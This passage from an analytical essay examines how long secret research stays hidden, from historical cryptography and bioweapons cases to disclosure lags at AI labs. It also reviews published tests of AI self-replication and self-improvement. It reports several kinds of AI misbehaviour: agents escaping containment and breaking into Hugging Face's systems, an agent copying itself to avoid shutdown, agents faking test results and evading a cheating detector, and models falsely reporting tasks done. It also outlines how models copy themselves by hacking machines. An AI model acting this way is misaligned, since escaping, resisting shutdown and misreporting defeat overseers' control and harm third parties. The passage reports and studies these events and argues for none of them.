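Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, left more evidence. An attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. The same key acts on both messages and cancels out when the attacker compares them, so he can follow the difference without knowing the key. An IBM team knew of the method by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977.

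*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how the IBM design team, which included Coppersmith, defended DES against differential cryptanalysis. DES passes data through eight substitution tables called S-boxes. For any given difference between two inputs to a table, 32 pairs of inputs are possible, and the designers required that no more than eight of them produce the same difference in the output. As a result, an attacker can't predict with much confidence how a difference will change over the cipher's 16 rounds.

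The full algorithm was public, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. Explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Many people took this secrecy as a sign of a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

Biham and Shamir developed the attack independently in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, and by 1990 it was in the open literature. It broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later estimated that attacking the full cipher would require the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages. The encyclopedia entry *Data Encryption Standard* notes that the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have, which strongly suggested that IBM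 had known about it. Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994. The S-boxes had been in a published standard since the 1970s, but outsiders could not recognise the clue until they had rediscovered the technique.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but set up no routine inspections. At about the same time, its leaders started a huge second weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes most of what is now known to people who had worked in Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. Some of them defected, and others spoke or wrote about the programme in Russia after 1991.

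The first major defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who approached the British embassy in Paris in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Anyone estimating the size of a hidden AI project could make the same mistake, even after learning that the project exists, because detecting a project is much easier than measuring it.

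Soviet leaders continued to hide the programme after Pasechnik disclosed it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes documents in which they debated how to cover it up while the United States and Britain protested. According to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, Pasechnik's information led Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush to press Mikhail Gorbachev to open the facilities to inspection. In 1992 Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, also defected, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had broken the treaty.

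Even the defectors knew only part of what had happened. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the highest level, and learned some of what they knew from military colleagues in informal conversation. Official documents from the time are still classified, and under Vladimir Putin senior officials went back to claiming that the work was purely defensive. A former employee of an AI company might likewise know a great deal about one team's experiments and very little about what management intended to do with them.

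### A suspicion that turned out to be wrong

In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of modern cryptography relies on. Each curve came with a "seed", a 20-byte number that anyone could run through a scrambling function to get one of the curve's constants. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

The scrambling prevented the agency from choosing a constant directly. But if it secretly knew of a weakness in a small share of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. People had some reason to suspect this, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Most specialists trusted the curves anyway, since decades of public research had found no such weakness.

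In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced the answer, which the company's staff had found with its AI model Claude. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. For the curve P-256, for instance, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered the reward for the solution, checked it by writing his own version of the program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

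The discovery rules out the best-known version of the suspicion by limiting how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda also allows the agency to choose any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, which raises the total to 2³⁰, about a billion. The attack two cryptographers described in 2017 needed a choice among 2⁷⁰ seeds, a trillion times as many. Valsorda still can't explain why the generator yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, but his allowance of 16 is large enough to account for this.

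Before the discovery, the best explanation came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered scrambling a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He seems to have been sincere, but his memory was wrong and led people to look for the wrong kind of answer. Interviews with AI company staff about events years earlier could mislead in the same way.

The NSA influenced DES, Dual_EC_DRBG and the elliptic curves in ways that outsiders could not fully check at the time. DES turned out to have a hidden strength and Dual_EC_DRBG a backdoor, while the curve seeds were ordinary random numbers. The agency's failure to explain its choices was poor evidence of whether they strengthened a standard, weakened it or did neither.

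### What the known cases leave out

| Case | What outsiders did not know | How long | What brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | Reactor and bomb research | About 5 years for the public (1940–1945), but only months for Soviet intelligence | Spies and, to a lesser extent, missing papers; then the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ's proof and methods | 6 years for the idea (1970–1976), nearly 28 for GCHQ's role | Independent rediscovery, then an official release |
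| Differential cryptanalysis | A way to attack ciphers, and the defence against it | About 16 years for the method (1974–1990), 20 for IBM's account | Independent rediscovery, which exposed clues in DES |
| Soviet biological weapons | The size and aims of the second programme | About 17 years for Western governments (1972–1989), 20 until the admission | Defectors |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | An innocent origin | 26 years (2000–2026) | Reconstruction of the random number generator |

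The durations in the table are probably shorter than those for secret research as a whole, because the table omits research that is still secret. Suppose 20 secret projects began in 1970, ten came to light within 20 years, and the other ten are still secret. A historian today would find only the first ten and conclude that such secrets last no more than 20 years, when half have lasted more than 50.

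Official releases make this worse. Ellis writes that cryptographic agencies normally reveal a secret only after showing that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Work that still gives an agency an advantage stays out of the record. When GCHQ's account appeared, Schneier noted that outsiders still didn't know whether the NSA had developed public-key cryptography before learning of it from others.

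The table is also a poor guide to which signals work. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, but nobody can count the programmes from which no one defected. Mistaken suspicions also tend to go unrecorded. Historians retell Flyorov's story because he was right, and a physicist who inferred a weapons project from a gap in publications that had an ordinary cause would probably have been forgotten. The suspicion about the curve seeds is an exception, because anyone can rerun the generator and see that the suspicion was wrong.

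For the same reason, these cases can't show how far secret research is ahead of public science on average. In cryptography alone, secret research led by about three months to 16 years, depending on the result, and public researchers were ahead on digital signatures.

### How AI companies differ

AI companies could keep secrets for a long time even though they are private firms. IBM was private too, and its team kept differential cryptanalysis quiet for about as long as a government agency might have. But IBM had a national security reason to stay silent and lost little by doing so. A frontier developer that needs investment would lose more by hiding a commercially useful system.

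AI researchers can also leave much more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. They can resign and take what they remember to a competitor, or talk to a journalist. But the Google DeepMind scientists who talked to the Financial Times disclosed only that the company limited publication, not what the withheld papers contained.

Outsiders can examine products on sale, as they did with DES, but they couldn't examine GCHQ's internal reports. Customers can test a released model, though they may fail to recognise what they find, as cryptographers did with the S-boxes. They can't test a model that the company uses only for its own work.

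Competition probably does the most to limit how long secrets last, because several companies at a similar level are likely to find the same methods at about the same time. In cryptography, the public learned of secret methods because academics rediscovered them and wanted to publish. If only competitors can rediscover an AI company's method, they will have the same commercial reasons to keep it private, so several companies could know about it while the public does not.

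## How long AI companies have held models and results before disclosing them

Known disclosure lags at frontier developers are much shorter than those in cryptography or weapons research. In five fairly well-documented cases, the company confirmed a model's existence between a few days and about ten months after it had the model or an early version. Companies seem to have become quicker to confirm that a model exists, but it is much less clear that they have become quicker to let people use it.

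### Five models

| Model | Existed by | First outside hints | Company confirmed it | Lag before confirmation | Public access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, when training ended | Rumours in late 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | From the same day |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | November 2023, as an early research result | November 2023, in press reports | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months | Preview from the same day |
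| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 at the latest | None well known | 19 July 2025 | At least a few days | Months away when announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Late February 2026 at the latest | Late March 2026, in a leak | Late March 2026; full announcement on 7 April | At least 4 weeks, or 6 to the announcement | Selected companies only |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 manuscripts | Late August 2026, in training | Early September 2026, among a few mathematicians | 8 September 2026 | About 2 weeks or less | Still unreleased on 6 October |

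Some people used GPT-4 before they knew it existed. In February 2023, Microsoft put a version of it in Bing, describing it only as a new and more powerful OpenAI model. Five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running it.

Hints about o1 appeared ten months before its release but were hard to interpret. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Guesses about Q* ranged from a minor result to something close to human-level intelligence. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. That September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The leak was good evidence that a project existed, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how important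 the project was.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, only days after the contest. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, contrast this model with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched publicly in early August, when the olympiad model was still months from release. Anyone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by GPT-5 that month would have underestimated it.

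Anthropic staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Fortune reported on the model about two weeks before the announcement, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft of it publicly accessible. Anthropic then offered the preview only to an exclusive group of companies, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, according to *Release tension* (2026).

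The lags in the table aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured from whichever milestone is known. GPT-4's lag is measured from the end of training, o1's from an early research result, and the 2026 mathematics model's from a point during training. GPT-4's lag would be longer than seven months if measured from the start of training.

Even a company's own statement can leave the dates unclear. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first version, and six to nine if he meant the second.

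### The 722 manuscripts

Competition helped lead OpenAI to disclose its 2026 mathematics model. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the rumours and a "step change" in its internal model's performance inspired it to set the model to work on all the prize problems that were still open.

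The agents took about 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI confirmed the model's existence three days later in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The model was significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only days before, so its newest public model was already behind its internal one, at least in mathematics. Without the rumours, outsiders might not have learned this for weeks or months.

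Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked together on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model had not looked up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI later said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI's earlier silence about training was informative in this case because it had answered the related question about access.

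On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results from the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many have proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI said that some results without such a proof could have issues, which it would fix quickly.

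OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. Companies seldom publish their number of attempts, and without it nobody can tell a reliable system from a lucky one. The model produced about one family of results for every eleven problems, which is only a rough success rate because a family need not correspond to exactly one problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. So outsiders have a fair idea of the model's mathematical ability and how much computing it uses, but they can't test whether it is equally good at designing training methods or debugging its own tools.

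A week earlier, mathematicians in an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." OpenAI used the group's advice on how to present the results and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

### Incidents that forced disclosure

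In summer 2026, some information about OpenAI's internal models became public because the models had affected other people's computers. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

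This is relevant to self-replication because the models escaped their developer's controls and gained access to another company's machines. But an intrusion doesn't show that a model can also take its own parameters and start a working copy, which would be harder to hide because the files are so large.

OpenAI paused some training in response, but the date of the pause is unclear from public accounts. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts it in July, while Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause.

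In early September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In another, they found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

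News of a second pause followed within hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, the public learned of the pause five or six days after it began, but Condon reports that OpenAI decided to pause only after the disclosure on the 25th. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

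These cases probably overrepresent incidents that outsiders could see. Hugging Face could inspect its own systems, anyone could look at the wiki page, and government agencies keep records of visits to their websites. If an agent escaped its test environment but stayed inside the company's network, only the company would have the logs. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within about a week, much faster than it disclosed some of the summer incidents. By then, lawmakers and journalists were already asking questions, so the speed may be weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would disclose an incident under less scrutiny.

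### A public discovery with secret contents

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, posted by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They did not specify the weaknesses publicly, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines."

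The statement doesn't name any affected algorithm. It says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies urge everyone to move to those standards, so the weaknesses are presumably in some of the older methods the standards replace. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies don't say whether elliptic curves are affected.

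Official descriptions of the danger don't quite match. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The same day, in a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is currently expensive or will take time to develop, but the public can't check whether either is the case.

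The companies' actions are more informative than either description. Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they will do so by the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Changing cryptography across a large company is slow and expensive, so the earlier deadline is decent evidence that people who have seen the findings take them seriously.

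Before December, an outsider who looked only at publications could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Anthropic was open about its work in cryptography. The company had just published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, but it had not published other, more sensitive findings unrelated to those papers. Two competitors reached similar findings at about the same time and also kept the details private.

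Developers would have less reason to announce a breakthrough in self-improvement than a weakness in cryptography. People who rely on weak cryptography need a warning so that they can replace it, and companies could warn them without explaining how to carry out an attack. If a company finds a much better way for AI to train AI, outsiders have nothing comparable to fix, so staying silent would not leave anyone's computers exposed. Staff or officials might still think the public should know.

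### Why a fixed lag can hide a growing gap

The same delay matters more when AI improves faster. One measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a given success rate, where length means how long a skilled person would need. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months and the public model is *L* months behind the internal one, the internal model's time horizon is longer by a factor of

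2^(*L*/*D*)

If a company's public model lags its internal model by six months, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the internal model can handle tasks 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag gives a factor of 2³, or 8. With a public model that can handle tasks that take a person 16 hours, the internal model could handle tasks of about 45 hours in the first case and 128 hours in the second.

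| Lag | Factor if the time horizon doubles every four months | Factor if it doubles every two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 |

To keep the factor constant, a company would have to shorten its lag in proportion to the doubling time. If progress doubles in speed, halving a three-month lag leaves the public exactly as far behind in ability as before. So lags can shrink while the difference in ability stays constant or even grows.

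The online essay *Model access for third parties* estimates that public models will probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. It suggests that insiders' advantage over outsiders in how much AI speeds up their research might grow from 2 times to 60 times. That forecast assumes the speedup grows faster than exponentially, which is a much stronger assumption than a steady doubling. Time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can handle, is also an imperfect stand-in for usefulness in research, because a model that can handle tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily make its developer's research eight times as fast.

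The lag also determines how many unreleased models a company has. Suppose it finishes a model every three months and releases each one six weeks later. Staff are then one model ahead of the public half the time. If the lag is four months, staff are always at least one model ahead, and they are two ahead for one month in every three. On average, the number of finished but unreleased models equals the lag divided by the interval between models. If AI lets a company finish models twice as often and the lag stays the same, the average number of unreleased models doubles.

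### Whether companies will release less

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects companies to wait longer before releasing their models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) notes that even the same delay leaves more progress undisclosed when progress is faster. He also argues that as companies get deeper into recursive self-improvement, they will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing their best models.

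Releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model for things customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. Patel also thinks that releases may become unpopular once each new model can replace another group of workers, and that companies may fear a government reaction. They could avoid much of that by using the models only internally.

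Patel argues that companies have less and less to gain from releasing models, relative to the alternative, because a company would make much more money in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current AI. Some people at the companies also fear that certain models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its successor, and he wants a rule requiring 90 days of public use before a model can be used that way.

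The strongest objection is that AI companies need revenue soon. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who argues that developers have only a few months after release to earn good margins on a frontier model before competitors catch up. Each week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption of a roughly global market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies. A developer that followed Patel's incentives would have to persuade investors to pay for those data centres while it withheld the product meant to repay them.

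Customers want the strongest models. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. This is evidence of commercial pressure to release models, but it also supports part of Patel's case, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. If AI-run research becomes valuable enough, a company may prefer to give the chips to its researchers.

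Astra's release is probably the best recent evidence against Patel. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating would have been a good reason to keep the model internal, but OpenAI added stronger safeguards and began releasing it within days.

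Other recent cases fit his prediction better. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies, and OpenAI published hundreds of results from its mathematics model while keeping the model internal. A company that announces results this way loses one of the usual reasons to release a model quickly, because it has already had much of the publicity.

The five models in the table don't show lags getting longer. The two longest known lags before confirmation, for GPT-4 and o1, are also the earliest. But five cases with different starting points can't establish a trend, and the dates of full public access are missing for some of the newer models. Patel's forecast also concerns a period when AI does most of the work of building AI, so these cases may have come too early to test it. His argument applies best to a company confident of its lead. In September 2026, a rumour that someone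 else had solved two prize problems led OpenAI to reveal an internal model within a week.

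## Published tests of AI copying itself and improving AI

Outsiders can test only the models a developer has released. Several groups have published experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves or do AI research, and the results set a minimum for what a developer could do. If a university team gets a public model to copy itself, a frontier developer could almost certainly get the same result, because it has models at least as good and much more computing power. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the developer has tried.

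A successful test shows only that an AI system can do the task the researchers set, and most published tasks are easier than self-copying or self-improvement in real conditions. A failure doesn't show the limit of what AI can do, since a better model, better tools or more attempts might succeed.

### Copying when researchers supply the access

In the best-known early test of copying, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai connected 32 language models to the same agent software, which let each model run commands on a computer. They chose open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An agent that relied on a model on OpenAI's servers could copy its software but not the model, so the copy would stop working if OpenAI switched the servers off.

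Each system ran in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. The researchers told it to set up a working copy of itself in a second container on the same physical machine. They supplied the login details but not the procedure, and left some necessary software off the list of requirements to see whether the system would detect the omission. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent software were both running in the new container and the copy responded to a greeting.

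Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves in at least one of ten trials. The two best, which used Mistral Large and a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters, succeeded in seven. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to copy themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

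Ten trials are too few to show that the other 21 systems lacked the ability, because a system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. The positive results are more reliable, but the test conditions made copying easier: the second container had a suitable processor, the login details worked, and nobody tried to stop the copy. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an online commentary on the Fudan group's work, argues that the work falls short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The commentary accepts that the group got agents to copy themselves to other file systems, which it says OpenAI had failed to do.

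Developers had reported much lower ability in their own models. According to Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in 2024 and OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini the following winter, and both companies found that the models could complete only a few of the key steps. But the models in the Fudan study ranked well below o1 on many public leaderboards, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the difference.

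The tasks explain some of the difference in results. Google DeepMind's tests involved a commercial cloud service and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan systems only had to use a login they already had. The agent software may explain more. Pan and colleagues had each model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked. They complain that the companies published too little about their own software to allow a comparison. A developer can therefore honestly report that its model failed, even though someone with different tools can get a similar model to succeed.

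*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a low score can be. It tested eight models on five simple tasks, such as duplicating their own code or placing a copy in a neighbouring container. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. GPT-5 passed only two of its five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, passed all five. GPT-5 could already write complex software, so it probably failed because of the test's indirect instructions or limits on computing resources, not a lack of skill.

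### The steps before and after copying

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separately tests each ability an AI system would need to copy itself outside a laboratory. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, setting up on new machines, and staying there while people try to regain control. AISI simulates outside services, such as payment processors, where it can.

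In the first round, which AISI published in 2025, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. These scores overstate how reliably the models succeed, because AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at each task will score just over 50%. Every model failed the identity check, which resembled those that banks use, and the models also struggled to get parameters past more realistic security.

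AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

One reason for that judgement is that a real attempt needs every step to work. If there were four steps and a model completed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. That would still be worrying if the model could keep trying without anyone noticing.

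RepliBench is better at showing that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't do the whole job, but one that passes them all might fail to combine them, or might meet defences that the simulation left out. A failure is evidence of inability only if the model tried. In the first round, some models reported that they had finished when they had done nothing, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. AISI later searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found no model that wrote about intending to do badly, though a model could underperform without writing about it.

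### Copying by breaking into other computers

In May 2026 the security group Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another computer, install what it needed, transfer a model and start it. The researchers told it which computers to attack but not what their weaknesses were.

Success rates for self-replication rose from 6% to 81% in a year for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The latest models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also reports that the larger of two open-weight Qwen models succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller but newer one in 33%.

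Opus 4.6 scored 81% by installing Qwen's parameters, not its own. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run on company servers and can't reach their own parameters, so both companies' models installed Qwen's in this test. The new copy was a Qwen agent, which would probably be worse than Opus at breaking into the next machine. Only the Qwen agents produced working copies of themselves. In one run, copies spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful move, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

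The researchers had deliberately made the target computers easy to break into. Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak computers, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. In reality, a model needs machines with powerful processors, and one set of parameters in the experiment took up about 119 gigabytes. Security experts told Live Science that moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

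Smaller models would avoid some of these problems. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether cheap household devices could be enough for self-replication. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed every step in these simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In four of five runs on an isolated network, GLM-5.2 got into all eight machines and started a model on each, and in the fifth run it did this on seven, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

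GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in those runs either. It installed a different model with 8 billion parameters, which is much easier to move than GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They estimated that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. A small model with that ability could install itself, so its copies could continue the process.

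Such a system would be slow. 华尔街见闻 describes a separate demonstration in which the researchers themselves set up a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 100-token command would take more than four minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days, much more slowly than in Palisade's simulation. But the system would be hard to shut down, because no central machine would control it.

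These studies suggest that frontier developers' internal models could very likely install an open-weight model on poorly defended machines if told to. Copying the developer's own best model would be much harder, because the company's security protects the model's parameters. Anthropic's study is a partial exception to the expectation that companies won't publicise work on self-replication, but its most detailed results concern another company's model, so they reveal little about what Claude can do.

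### Whether a system would try without instructions

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the system to copy itself. Pan and colleagues also report a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. This is probably the most direct published evidence of a tendency to replicate. But the researchers constructed the situation, and a few runs don't show how often a system would do this elsewhere.

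AISI wrote in its trends report that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Accounts of two incidents describe related behaviour, but not an agent copying itself. In a December 2025 study described by Live Science, researchers with links to Alibaba said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, which is one way to pay for computing power. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

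### An agent that rewrites its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest public example of a self-modifying system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, described it in May 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such a proof is almost never possible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

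It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a few simple tools for reading and editing files, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and so are those with few descendants.
2. A language model reads records of that agent's failures and proposes a change. The agent then edits its own code to make the change.
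3. The new version attempts a set of programming problems, which gives it a score.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The archive keeps the system from getting stuck by saving versions that score below the current best, since a change that lowers the score at first may make a better one possible later. The agents improved less when the researchers removed the archive. They also improved less when the part that modifies agents stayed the same, which suggests that some of the gain came from agents getting better at modifying agents.

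After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. Useful changes included more precise tools for editing files and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. One run cost about $22,000.

The underlying language model never changed, so this was self-improvement of tools only. Training better models has mattered more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it within two years. AISI found that the advantage of agents with the best outside tools over minimally equipped ones peaked in late 2024 and has since shown signs of shrinking. If that continues, a system that can edit only its own tools will have less to gain.

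The project also produced a small but clear example of cheating. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't, and faked the output. The researchers added a score for detecting this, and one agent got a perfect result by removing the markers that the detector relied on. Self-modifying systems need a reliable measure of improvement, but this system had access to part of the measure used to score it.

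Outsiders could run this experiment because it used a commercial model and a public benchmark. A developer could run the same process with a stronger internal model and many more rounds. It could also train the next model on the successful attempts, as the researchers suggested for future work. The published result does not show whether any developer has done so.

### Improvements that Google used before announcing them

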